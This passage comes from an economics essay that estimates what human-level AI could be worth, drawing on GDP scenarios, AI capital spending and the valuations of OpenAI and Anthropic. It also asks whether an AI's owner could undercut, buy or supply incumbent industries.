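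AI Frontiers traces the spread to three disagreements, including one about which tasks AI will be able to do. Acemoglu separates easy tasks, whose results anyone can check, from hard ones such as diagnosing a patient or hiring the right candidate. He argues that AI will affect only about 5% of output. Korinek sees difficulty as a continuous range and expects AI to keep moving on to harder tasks. Valuing human-level AI means adopting Korinek's view on this point, because such an AI can by definition do the hard cognitive tasks too.

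Economists also disagree about how quickly laws, liability rules and habits will let businesses use what AI can do, and about whether AI can speed up research. Both questions would remain open even if AI reached human-level ability. For example, hospitals and insurers could take years to accept an AI that reads X-rays better than a radiologist.

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (2026), by Korinek, the growth economist Charles Jones and colleagues, published by an institute at Anthropic, presents a newer model that combines many of these assumptions. In its scenarios of modest, substantial and extreme change, US GDP in 2030 is 1.6%, 8.3% and 32% higher than it would be without AI. The modest case is close to Acemoglu's forecast. In the extreme case, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and GDP is growing 15% a year.

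Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the three cases. They surveyed 10,980 US adults about what AI will be able to do and how widely people will use it, and the median answers led to roughly the substantial case. The survey shows what the public expects, though most respondents have no special knowledge of AI.

Even in the model's extreme case, faster discovery raises labor productivity by well under 1% by 2030, because laboratory work and other physical tasks hold research back. Korinek and colleagues think this is probably a lower bound, because the model stops in 2030 and leaves out some of the ways AI research could speed up AI itself. Russell's ten-year version requires growth of 26% a year for a decade, well beyond even their extreme case.

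### What AI investment implies

Companies that spend hundreds of billions of dollars on data centers presumably expect to earn the money back, so their spending is evidence of how productive they think AI will be. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) uses the spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle to estimate a gain in productivity.

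In 2022 the five companies invested $155 billion. Wachter and Wachter assume that a quarter of AI equipment wears out or becomes obsolete each year, and that the 2022 investment only replaced what was lost that way. The companies would then have owned about $620 billion of equipment. Investment rose to $381 billion in 2025, and the forecasts are $755 billion for 2026 and about $1.1 trillion for 2027. Investment from 2024 through 2027 would total $2,452 billion.

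In their model, the best amount of equipment to own is proportional to productivity. If AI becomes *x* times as productive, the companies want *x* times as much equipment. They buy the extra equipment and the usual replacements in the first year, and then replace a quarter of the larger stock in each of the next three years:

2,452 / 620 = (x − 1) + 0.25 + 3 × 0.25x

Solving this gives an *x* of about 2.7. The 2.7-fold gain applies only to the AI sector, which made up about 3% of the economy before the boom. That gain alone would add about 5 percentage points to GDP by 2030 and raise the sector's share to 8%.

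Wachter and Wachter also consider further gains of the same size, with a 50% chance of one in 2029 and another in 2030. If both happen, GDP grows by another 58 percentage points by 2030 and AI makes up 39% of the economy. They chose 50% because it is the point of greatest uncertainty, so it isn't evidence that such gains are likely. Windfall Trust's *Brief #13*, a commentary on the paper, recommends treating the larger scenarios as extremes rather than central forecasts.

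Even the 2.7 figure assumes that the spending will at least break even. The managers could be wrong, as telecommunications companies were in the late 1990s when they laid far more fiber-optic cable than customers needed. Each company might also be building enough to serve most of the market, although they can't all win it. Wachter and Wachter tested this by assuming each company expected to be the only survivor. The gain needed to justify its spending then ranged from 2.0 times for Amazon to 6.1 times for Oracle, so the spending implies high expectations even then.

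For the years after 2030, Wachter and Wachter use the standard formula for a growing income. An income that grows by *g* a year is worth its next payment divided by (*r* − *g*), where *r* is the yearly return investors want. In May 2026 the dividends of the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, came to about 1% of the share price. If investors want a return of 8% a year, they must expect dividends to grow by about 7% a year. Wachter and Wachter attribute this growth to the chance of further AI gains, and calculate that chance at about 4% a year.

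This step is weaker than the first. The dividend figure omits the cash that companies return to shareholders through buybacks, so investors may expect much less than 7% growth. Most companies in the index also don't sell AI.

The paper also estimates the value of the work done by the millions of AIs that Amodei envisions, running at 10 to 100 times human speed. It treats them as 300 million extra workers who each produce $175,000 a year, the average for a cognitive worker. That comes to $52 trillion a year, 22 times the output that the model predicts for the AI sector at the end of 2027. This estimate, like the one that values AI 2027's copies at $100 an hour, ignores how so many extra workers would lower the value of each one's work.

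### Working backward from OpenAI and Anthropic

Wachter and Wachter assume that AI investment will pay off. Peterson (2026), in *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?*, asks how much revenue OpenAI and Anthropic would need for that to happen. He starts from the price investors paid for each company and works backward to the revenue it would need ten years later.

The prices are $852 billion for OpenAI in March 2026 and $965 billion for Anthropic in May. OpenAI was then taking in about $24 billion a year and Anthropic at least $47 billion. Peterson sets the price equal to the present value of the company's free cash flow, which is the money left after operating costs, taxes and investment:

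price = sum over years 1 to 10 of [revenue × margin / (1 + r)^year] + [year-ten cash flow × (1 + g)] / [(r − g)(1 + r)^10]

The margin is free cash flow as a share of revenue. In the main case, it rises steadily from −10% to 25% over ten years, the discount rate *r* is 15%, and cash flow grows at a rate *g* of 2% a year after year ten. Peterson assumes that revenue grows at a constant rate and solves for the rate that makes the two sides equal.

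If OpenAI's revenue grew 49% a year, it would reach $1.32 trillion in year ten. At a 25% margin, its cash flow that year would be $330 billion. All its later earnings would be worth $2.59 trillion at that point, or about $640 billion today, discounted at 15% a year. That is three-quarters of the company's $852 billion price.

Anthropic needs $1.47 trillion, so the two companies together need $2.79 trillion. If investors accept a 10% return and the margin reaches 40%, the total falls to $733 billion. Most of the drop comes from the lower discount rate. Changing only the rate brings the total down to $1.21 trillion, while changing only the margin brings it down to $1.68 trillion.

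If a single AI's income halves every year, over 90% of its value comes from the first three years. By contrast, about three-quarters of the value of OpenAI and Anthropic comes from earnings after year ten, from models that don't exist yet, so investors are paying for the companies' ability to keep replacing their models and stay ahead of rivals. If Peterson counts only half of the value beyond year ten, the required revenue rises from $2.79 trillion to $4.56 trillion.

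Early losses further raise the revenue OpenAI needs. In the main case, OpenAI generates about $15 billion of cash over the first five years. According to the *Financial Times*, a private OpenAI presentation instead projected that the company would use up $278 billion between 2026 and 2030. With those losses spread evenly, OpenAI would need $1.63 trillion of revenue in year ten instead of $1.32 trillion.

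The 40% margin in the cheaper case is also optimistic. Peterson calculates that ServiceNow, which sells business software by subscription, had about 34.5% of its revenue left as cash in fiscal 2025. Accenture, a consulting and outsourcing company, had 15.6%. An AI company that sold finished work the way Accenture does could charge more for each job, but would probably keep a smaller share of its revenue.

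### Is there enough spending to go around?

To judge whether such revenue is possible, Peterson imagines different totals for what customers worldwide might spend on AI software and services in 2036, including finished work. OpenAI and Anthropic together would need these shares:

| Total spending in 2036 | To reach $2.79 trillion | To reach $733 billion |
|---|---|---|
| $2 trillion | 139.5% | 36.6% |
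| $5 trillion | 55.8% | 14.7% |
| $10 trillion | 27.9% | 7.3% |

The totals are assumptions, not forecasts. A share above 100% is impossible, and even a lower one could be hard to reach, because much of the money goes to companies that use AI to serve their own customers. Peterson therefore splits the share into two parts: how much of customers' spending reaches AI model developers, and how much of that goes to OpenAI and Anthropic.

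The second part is already large in one market. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026), Anthropic receives 55% of what businesses spend on direct access to language models, nearly twice OpenAI's share, so the two companies together receive about 83%. If they kept that share of all developers' sales, they would take 55.8% of a $5 trillion market only if developers received 67 cents of every dollar customers spent.

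Ordinary subscriptions would contribute little. Peterson estimates that 200 million consumer subscriptions and 100 million business ones would bring in $52.8 billion a year. In the cheaper case, OpenAI alone would still need about $295 billion from customers who pay by use, and in the main case $1.27 trillion. It could reach these amounts only if customers used its models for a large part of their work.

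Alternatively, the companies could do the work themselves and charge for results. For comparison, Accenture generated $10.9 billion of free cash flow in fiscal 2025, while Peterson's main case requires $330 billion a year from OpenAI and $367 billion from Anthropic. Each would need a business 30 to 34 times the size of Accenture, unless AI made such services much more profitable.

### Valuations and revenue in December 2026

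Investors have since raised their valuations of both companies. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November at $83 each, which valued it at about $1.5 trillion, including shares that employees and others have a right to receive, according to *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion* (Inquisitr, 2026). When trading opened at $111.50, the company was briefly worth over $2 trillion, according to *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* (Constantin, 2026). *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (Bhuiyan, 2026) values the company at only $1.3 trillion at the closing price of $97, probably because it counts fewer shares.

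EconoTimes reports that the shares traded at around $82 in late November and above $110 on December 1, around the time Anthropic joined an index of large companies. On the fully diluted share count, that added about $500 billion to the company's value in a week. Expected profits over the coming decades are unlikely to have changed that much in a week, which is a reason not to rely too much on any one day's price.

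OpenAI has been trying to raise $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. It had reportedly raised $11 billion by early November (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*). In early December it extended the deadline (Pritchard, 2026, *OpenAI Struggles to Close Its $20 Billion Round*).

Revenue has grown quickly too, mostly at Anthropic. It took in nearly $4.6 billion in all of 2025, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Puts a $518 Billion Price Tag on AI Ambition* (2026), and $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026. OpenAI took in $10 billion that quarter. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) reports that OpenAI's sales pace hadn't risen in two months and that its quarterly results were almost 20% below its own projections. The two companies may account for sales through cloud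 platforms differently, so their revenues aren't fully comparable.

As an illustration, Peterson's formula gives these requirements with the newer figures. Anthropic's valuation assumes a share price of $110, and its yearly revenue is four times the third-quarter figure:

| | Valuation | Current yearly revenue | Year-ten revenue needed, main case | Year-ten revenue needed, 10% return and 40% margin |
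|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $1.25 trillion | $50 billion | $1.9 trillion | $0.5 trillion |
| Anthropic | $2.0 trillion | $68 billion | $3.1 trillion | $0.8 trillion |
| Both | $3.25 trillion | $118 billion | $5.0 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

The requirements have risen by almost 80% since the spring, even though the companies now start from much higher revenue. The higher starting point hardly helps, because most of the value depends on revenue in year ten. In the main case, both companies would have to grow by about 45% a year for ten years. They have recently grown much faster, by about 50% in a single quarter, but OpenAI's flat sales in the autumn show that such growth can stop abruptly.

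Revenue of $5.0 trillion would be about 60% of what US workers now earn in jobs that people can do from home. At $100 an hour, the two companies would have to sell 50 billion hours of work a year, the work of 25 million full-time employees. If competition cut the price to $10, they would have to sell ten times as many hours, the work of 250 million people. OpenAI may already have had enough computing power in 2025 to produce tokens for millions of workers, so finding buyers looks harder than supplying the hours.

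### How much would the owners keep?

OpenAI and Anthropic together are worth about 0.02% of the $13.5 quadrillion in gains that Russell describes. One reason is that innovators usually keep very little of what their technology is worth, about 2.2% in Nordhaus's estimate, because rivals copy it or make something better and prices fall.

The early figures for generative AI are similar. Going by Collis and Brynjolfsson's estimate for 2024, the largest sellers' US revenue was about 7% of revenue and consumer surplus combined, before they paid for chips, electricity and staff. Anthropic had an operating loss of more than $8 billion in 2025.

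Other companies also take a share before the owners of an AI do. In 2025, 47% of Anthropic's revenue came through the marketplaces of cloud companies, which kept about 16% of those sales as fees. Anthropic has also committed to spending at least $518 billion on computing infrastructure over about a decade. It must pay around 80% of that even if customers don't buy enough to use the capacity, in which case its shareholders will take the loss.

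An AI's developer may earn only its usual fees when the AI helps make a valuable discovery. In a joint project between OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks, GPT-5 proposed experiments that Ginkgo's automated laboratory ran, and the experiments cut the cost of producing one protein by 40%. Ginkgo now sells a product based on the work, and neither company has disclosed any royalty for OpenAI. Peterson points out that the profit from an invention often goes to whoever owns the factories or sales networks needed to bring it to market.

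Nordhaus's percentage also makes it possible to compare the forecasts with the companies' share prices. Wachter and Wachter project US GDP of about $31.5 trillion for 2026. As an illustration, suppose AI permanently raised that by the amounts in Korinek and colleagues' three scenarios, with a discount rate of 5% and no allowance for the wait until 2030:

| | Yearly gain | Present value | 2.2% of present value |
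|---|---|---|---|
| Modest change, US | $0.5 trillion | $10 trillion | $0.2 trillion |
| Substantial change, US | $2.6 trillion | $52 trillion | $1.2 trillion |
| Extreme change, US | $10 trillion | $202 trillion | $4.4 trillion |
| Russell's estimate, world | $674 trillion | $13,480 trillion | $297 trillion |

OpenAI and Anthropic's combined value of $3.25 trillion lies between the substantial and extreme rows. The comparison is rough because the companies also sell outside the United States, they have to share the innovators' part with Google, chip designers and many others, and GDP leaves out much of the surplus that Nordhaus counted. Still, investors seem to expect either very large effects on the economy or a much bigger share for the owners than innovators used to get. To justify that value in the modest scenario, the two companies would have to keep about a third of the entire US gain.

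The bottom row shows how much a small share could be worth. If Russell's tenfold increase were certain and immediate, 2.2% of it would be worth about 90 times as much as the two companies are today. Investors evidently think that the increase is unlikely, is far off, or would mostly go to others. They also demand higher returns than Russell's 5%, but at 15% the owners' share would still be worth $99 trillion.

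AI's owners could keep more than 2.2% if AI replaces workers instead of only making them more productive. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, workers' share of US income falls from 60% to 45%. For every $100 of income without AI, there would be $132 with it. Workers would get about $59 of that, close to the $60 they would get without AI, and owners of capital would get $73 instead of $40. But capital in their model includes buildings, machines and power plants as well as AI. The AI developer's share of the extra $33 would depend on whether anyone else could supply the same work.

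## Could its earnings let it displace established industries?

The owner of a human-level AI could try to take over an established industry by charging less than the firms already in it, by buying them, or by supplying them with AI until they depend on it. A single AI might earn enough to compete with a small translation agency, but not enough to buy a bank.

### Undercutting incumbents

For every $100 that FTI Consulting charged its clients in 2025, it spent about $68 on consultants' pay and other direct costs and $21 on selling and administration. Suppose a new firm used AI to halve the direct costs, even after paying for computing. The same work would cost it $55, so it could charge $70 and make $15. An incumbent with FTI's costs would lose $19 at that price.

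Undercutting established firms takes much less money than buying them. The new firm has to pay for computing, sales staff and insurance, and stay in business until it has enough clients. It doesn't need a license in software and most consulting. Winning large clients will take time, because they will want to see a record of good work and many will be tied to their current supplier until a contract runs out.

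The price advantage lasts only until the incumbents get similar AI. If they rent a model that halves their direct costs, they can make money at $70 too. Birjandi and Zadeh report that Cornerstone Research, an economic consultancy, already uses AI agents throughout its casework, and that professionals replicate all the results before using them in litigation.

Clients can use AI too. The bank JPMorgan Chase has automated some of the document review and contract work that law firms used to do for it. AI could therefore shrink the consulting industry without any AI company taking it over. The number of consultants at Charles River Associates fell 5.8% in fiscal 2024. Birjandi and Zadeh link this to AI, though a fall of that size could have other causes.

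### The fall in software shares

Investors began to worry about AI undercutting established companies in early 2026. On January 30, Anthropic released plug-ins for its Claude Cowork agent that automate tasks in law, sales, marketing and data analysis. On February 3, shares in Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal database Westlaw, fell nearly 18%. The British legal analytics provider RELX fell 14%, and LegalZoom fell 19.7%, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's new AI tools deepen selloff in data analytics and software stocks* (2026). By February 4, US software and services shares had lost about $830 billion in six trading days, according to Reuters' *$1 Trillion Erased from Software Stocks on AI Fears* (2026).

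The S&P 500 software and services index lost more than 26% between late January and its April low, as investors feared that companies would use AI to build their own programs. It then recovered, and by October 6 it was up 5% for the year (Jose, 2026, *US software stocks scale fresh 2026 highs as AI disruption worries fade*). The forecast for the sector's 2026 earnings growth had risen from 13.8% at the end of March to 20.6%.

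If AI had been taking customers from software companies on a large scale, that forecast should have fallen. The sell-off is evidence of what investors feared, but weak evidence of lost business. AI may not explain all of the fall, since Thomson Reuters shares had already fallen about 22% in 2025. But share prices depend on earnings many years away, so one good year doesn't prove the fear wrong. Brian Mulberry of Zacks Investment Management expects the real test in the second half of 2027, when there may be enough data centers to make AI coding a bigger threat.

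The recovery has also been uneven. In late November, according to the *Financial Times*, software shares were slightly down for the year again. Salesforce and Adobe had lost more than 30% and Intuit 58%, while the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks had gained 72% and 89%. Large customer bases and private data had reassured investors about some companies. Morningstar's *Thomson Reuters Shares Slide After Anthropic Unveils AI Tool Targeting Legal-Workflow Business* similarly says that AI threatens Thomson Reuters' tools for automating lawyers' work more than its legal database.

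### Buying them

A buyer gets a company's customers, licenses and staff all at once, but needs far more money. Accenture's free cash flow is $10.9 billion a year, so a buyer who wanted a 10% annual return and expected no growth would pay $109 billion for the company.

A whole industry's equipment can cost several times as much. For example, the five technology companies in Wachter and Wachter's study had about $620 billion worth of equipment before most of the AI boom.

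As an illustration, suppose an AI's owner sells every human hour's worth of work for $100 and spends $20 of that on computing. This is how long it would take to save enough to buy Accenture or the equipment:

| The owner's AIs | Yearly profit | Years to buy Accenture | Years to buy the equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| One at 10 times human speed | $7 million | 16,000 | 88,000 |
| One at 100 times | $70 million | 1,600 | 8,800 |
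| 1,000 at 100 times | $70 billion | 1.6 | 8.8 |
| 1,000 at 100 times, selling at $25 an hour | $4.4 billion | 25 | 140 |

These profits don't subtract taxes or the costs of sales staff and human checking. The third row is close to the most an owner could earn at today's prices, because a thousand such AIs would add about 1% to the supply of work that people can do from home. If competition cut the price to $25, the owner would need a generation to buy even one large company.

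An owner doesn't have to save the money first, though, because investors will pay now for profits they expect later. Peterson lists $122 billion in commitments from OpenAI's funding round in March 2026, when the company was taking in about $2 billion a month. Those commitments equal about five years of revenue at that rate, and are more than the price of Accenture in this example.

An AI company can also pay with its own shares. Accenture's $109 billion price is about 13% of OpenAI's $852 billion valuation in the same funding round. If fear of AI drives down an incumbent's share price, the incumbent becomes cheaper to buy. After a 26% fall, Accenture would cost about $81 billion.

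But money spent on a consultancy can't also buy chips, and OpenAI already expects to use up a lot of cash by 2030. Investors willing to pay for better models may be less willing to pay for an old business whose staff and clients could leave after the sale.

Large purchases need permission too. Competition authorities can delay or block them, and bank regulators must approve the buyer of a bank. According to OpenAI (2026), even its agreement to buy Tomoro, a consultancy with about 150 engineers and other specialists, was subject to regulatory approval.

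OpenAI has also acquired part of a business without paying cash. In December 2025 it took a stake in Thrive Holdings, which acquires and builds businesses, and began working with it on accounting and IT services (OpenAI, 2025). In exchange for the stake, OpenAI provides a research team and other resources, according to *OpenAI takes stake in Thrive Holdings in latest enterprise AI push* (Lamba and Hu, 2025).

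PYMNTS's *Thrive Holdings Raises $2 Billion to Buy and Rewire Services Firms* (2026) reports that Thrive Holdings usually buys control of companies that have bought smaller firms, and then introduces AI tools. The smaller firms' owners keep a meaningful share of their businesses. In July 2026 Thrive Holdings was raising about $2 billion from SoftBank and two other investors, on top of an earlier $1 billion.

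At a 10% return, $3 billion would buy firms with about $300 million of yearly cash flow, so Thrive Holdings is far from controlling the accounting industry. The deal is also a poor guide to what an independent company would give up for OpenAI's help, because Thrive Holdings' founder, Thrive Capital, is one of OpenAI's main investors. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Takes Stake in Thrive Holdings, Adding to Circular Deals* (2025) counts the stake among OpenAI's circular deals with its backers. OpenAI hasn't disclosed the size of its stake or any profit from it, so we can't tell whether AI has made these firms more valuable.

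### Supplying them

Supplying AI to established companies requires the fewest permissions, because those companies already have the licenses. It also takes less money than buying the companies, since their fees help pay for the chips. But the supplier may need years to gain any power this way, and will gain it only if switching to another AI is expensive.

Suppose a bank pays $1 million a year for AI, and moving its systems to an equally good model would cost $500,000. If the bank plans two years ahead, the supplier can charge up to $250,000 a year more before switching would save the bank money. That is a good profit, but it doesn't give the supplier control of the bank. A supplier with no close rival could charge much more, though the leading models have rarely kept their lead for more than a few months.

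Some incumbents have chosen to sell AI companies' models. In August 2026, IBM agreed to build OpenAI's models into its consulting services (Greiner, 2026, *IBM consultants will deploy OpenAI services*).

Both leading AI companies have also set up businesses to help customers use their models. On May 4, 2026, Anthropic announced one with the investment firms Blackstone and Hellman & Friedman and the bank Goldman Sachs. Its engineers build AI systems for mid-sized companies. For a group of medical practices, for example, they might build tools that reduce the time doctors spend on records and insurance approvals.

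*Anthropic takes shot at consulting industry in joint venture* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes the venture as a direct competitor to the world's largest consulting firms. It may become one, but firms such as Accenture, Deloitte and PwC still lead enterprise AI work for the largest customers, according to Anthropic's *Building a new enterprise AI services company* (2026).

The venture's early sales won't settle the question either. Quartz (2026) reports that its first customers will include companies its backers have invested in, so it won't have to compete openly for all of its business. Anthropic also reportedly holds only a minority stake, in which case most of any profit would go to the other investors.

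A week later OpenAI launched the OpenAI Deployment Company, which it controls, with more than $4 billion from investors, including the consultancies McKinsey, Bain & Company and Capgemini. Axios' *OpenAI launches AI consulting arm valued at $14 billion* (2026) suggests that the consultancies may want an early look at OpenAI's plans, but may also be funding their own replacement. Their investment at least suggests that they take the risk of being replaced seriously.

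Axios also reports that the investors have a guaranteed minimum return of 17.5% and a limit on their profits. It isn't clear whether the 17.5% is per year. If it is the total return, the investors would get back at least $4.7 billion on $4 billion. If it is a yearly return compounded for five years, they would get back at least about $9 billion. OpenAI would keep the profits above the limit, but it apparently had to offer investors substantial protection to raise the money.

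The new company is also short of people. In July it bought a second AI consultancy, Northslope, according to *OpenAI buys Northslope to sell AI adoption, not models* (Dina, 2026). *全力推动企业部署AI！微软之后，OpenAI成立“FDE公司”* (赵颖, 2026), citing a *Wall Street Journal* article, reports that the company then had hundreds of engineers but was still choosing its first customers.

The engineers OpenAI assigns to clients usually work in teams of one to five and stay for months or years. If 500 engineers worked in teams of four and spent six months with each client, they could serve 250 clients a year. The Deployment Company's partners sponsor more than 2,000 businesses, so serving them all at that rate would take more than eight years. Anthropic plans to spend $100 million training 10,000 such engineers by the end of 2027. A human-level AI could take over much of their work, but the client's staff would still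 have to explain how the business runs and agree to change it.

### Would companies run by AIs win?

Carl Shulman expects AI to change industries much more than these ventures have. According to 80,000 Hours' summary, he describes a future in which companies run entirely by AIs are so much faster and cheaper that they gradually drive out companies that rely on people's decisions.

Suppose a company has to make 20 decisions, one after another, to improve a product, and then needs a week to see how customers react. If an AI makes each decision in an hour, the company can complete about 47 rounds a year. If a manager also takes a day to approve each decision, it can complete only 13.

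The AI-run company improves its product more than three times as often, but an incumbent could also let an AI make the decisions. Many incumbents would probably be slow to do so, because managers would have to give up power and regulators may want a person to be responsible. Shulman's argument is most convincing in industries where new companies can let an AI make the decisions and incumbents can't or won't.

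Computers haven't had such large effects so far. They replaced the people who used to do calculations for a living, but billions of times as much arithmetic didn't produce billions of times as much income. Shulman estimates that each doubling of computing power has raised the computer industry's revenue by only about 15%. He attributes this to computers doing only a small part of the economy's tasks, and expects each doubling to at least double revenue once AI can replace people broadly.

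His scenario also requires more than remote work. The AIs match top professionals, run on as little power as a human brain, and later control robots that can do any physical job. An AI limited to a computer would still depend on other companies for physical work. Andon Labs' AI-run shops have lost money, but this neither supports nor refutes Shulman's scenario, because the models that run them fall well short of the AI he has in mind.

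Shulman also argues against the view that regulation would stop rapid growth. He points out that restrictions on building vary from place to place, that cities have gone up very quickly in China and Dubai, and that more construction happens when the payoff is higher. A country that held AI back would also risk falling behind its rivals. That risk might weaken the rules that protect incumbents, but countries have kept many costly rules for decades.

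In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on changes in people and organizations than on what AI can do. They still expect rapid improvement and take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research. But they see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable results and its performance on open-ended tasks, which include much of the work of running a company.

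The difficulty of installing AI in existing companies supports their view. Arnaud Fournier, the Deployment Company's chief technology officer, says that the gap between what models can do and how people use them has never been so large. A new company run by AIs would avoid part of this problem because it has no old habits to change, but it would still have to wait for customers, suppliers and regulators to accept it.

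### Renting out the best model or keeping it

An AI's owner could keep its best model for its own companies, so incumbents would have to use a worse one. Whether this would pay depends on how much the owner could earn by renting the best model out.

In the consulting example, AI saves $34 on every $100 of fees. Suppose the industry bills $10 billion a year. If the model's owner rented it to every incumbent and could charge them the whole saving, the owner would earn $3.4 billion a year. If the owner kept the model to itself and did the work at today's fees, it would earn $45 on every $100 of fees, so it would need about three-quarters of the market to earn as much.

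But sellers rarely get the whole saving. If the owner could charge only a fifth of it, renting out the model would bring in $680 million, and the owner would earn more by keeping the model if it could win about 15% of the market. Sellers may currently get even less than a fifth, since GPT-5's price was under 2% of the most its work could have been worth to clients.

Competition from other models is one reason for such low prices, and it would also hurt an owner who kept its model to itself. If the incumbents can rent a rival AI that saves them $30 instead of $34, they can do the work for $59, and competition pushes the fee toward that level. An owner with costs of $55 would then make only about $4 on work that used to bring in $100. Keeping the model pays only if it is well ahead of anything the incumbents can rent, and stays ahead long enough to win a large part of the market.

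An owner has more reason to keep a model that can produce valuable inventions, such as new drugs, because the owner would then receive the profit from sales and not just the usual fees.

Peterson gives the example of Isomorphic Labs, which grew out of Google DeepMind and is developing its own drug candidates. Anthropic has bought a biotechnology startup, Coefficient Bio, reportedly for $400 million. These examples show that some AI companies are interested in owning discoveries, which means paying for the failures too, but neither is evidence that an AI company is withholding its best model from customers.

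### Who controls the other assets?

The business scholar David Teece's 1986 paper *Profiting from Technological Innovation* offers an explanation for why inventors often earn less from a technology than other firms do. To make money from a technology, a firm needs complementary assets such as factories, licenses, distribution and customer trust. As Peterson summarizes the theory, some of the profits may go to the firms that control these assets instead of to the inventor.

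The advantage goes to the owner of whichever is scarcer, the technology or the other assets. If five companies sell similar AI and only one company has the right factory, the factory's owner can make the AI companies compete for its business. The reverse is true if there is only one such AI and many suitable factories.

The assets and permissions that a newcomer needs differ widely between industries:

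| Industry | Assets besides AI | Permissions | What takes time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Customers, private data | Few | Persuading customers to switch |
| Consulting | Reputation, contacts, expert witnesses | Few, except in court | Building a record |
| Pharmaceuticals | Laboratories, trial results, factories | Approval of each drug | Clinical trials |
| Banking | Capital, deposits, borrowers' records | A banking license | Finding out which loans fail |
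| Manufacturing | Factories, machines, suppliers | Safety and building permits | Construction |

Software is the easiest of these to enter, because an AI can make and deliver the whole product through a computer. Consulting is nearly as easy, except where clients need someone with a reputation or credentials. Birjandi and Zadeh expect economic consulting to employ fewer people, but think fees for the experts who testify may rise. AI can't replace those experts' reputations or credentials, so they could gain from cheaper analysis even if junior analysts lose their jobs.

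In pharmaceuticals, time and permission matter more than the cost of professional work. Suppose a drug takes ten years to develop, including eight years of trials and approval that stay the same length. Even an infinitely fast AI would then save at most two years. It could work on many drugs at once, but each would need its own trials. An AI company could avoid some of the wait by buying a drug maker or sharing profits with one, which is easier than replacing the industry.

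A bank needs capital, meaning its own money, to absorb losses. If regulators required $10 of capital for every $100 of loans, a bank would need $100 billion of capital to lend $1 trillion. An AI that earned $70 million a year could support another $700 million of loans each year. Its owner could again raise money from investors, but would also need a license and depositors' trust.

Banks can also bring in AI without giving up any of these assets. An OpenAI engineer helped the Spanish bank BBVA build a tool for analyzing credit risk, after the bank's own team had worked on it for months. The tool's accuracy rose from under 60% to 80%. People still have to check much of its work, and BBVA keeps the customers and the loans. BBVA is an investor in the Deployment Company, so it has a reason to describe the project favorably.

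Manufacturing needs the most physical equipment, and a faster AI doesn't speed up physical processes such as concrete setting. Manufacturers may also want to develop their own AI. The robot maker Figure stopped working with OpenAI in 2025 because it needed models designed for its robots, while OpenAI was working on much broader uses. An AI company will struggle to displace a manufacturer that can build the AI it needs, and may also lose it as a customer.
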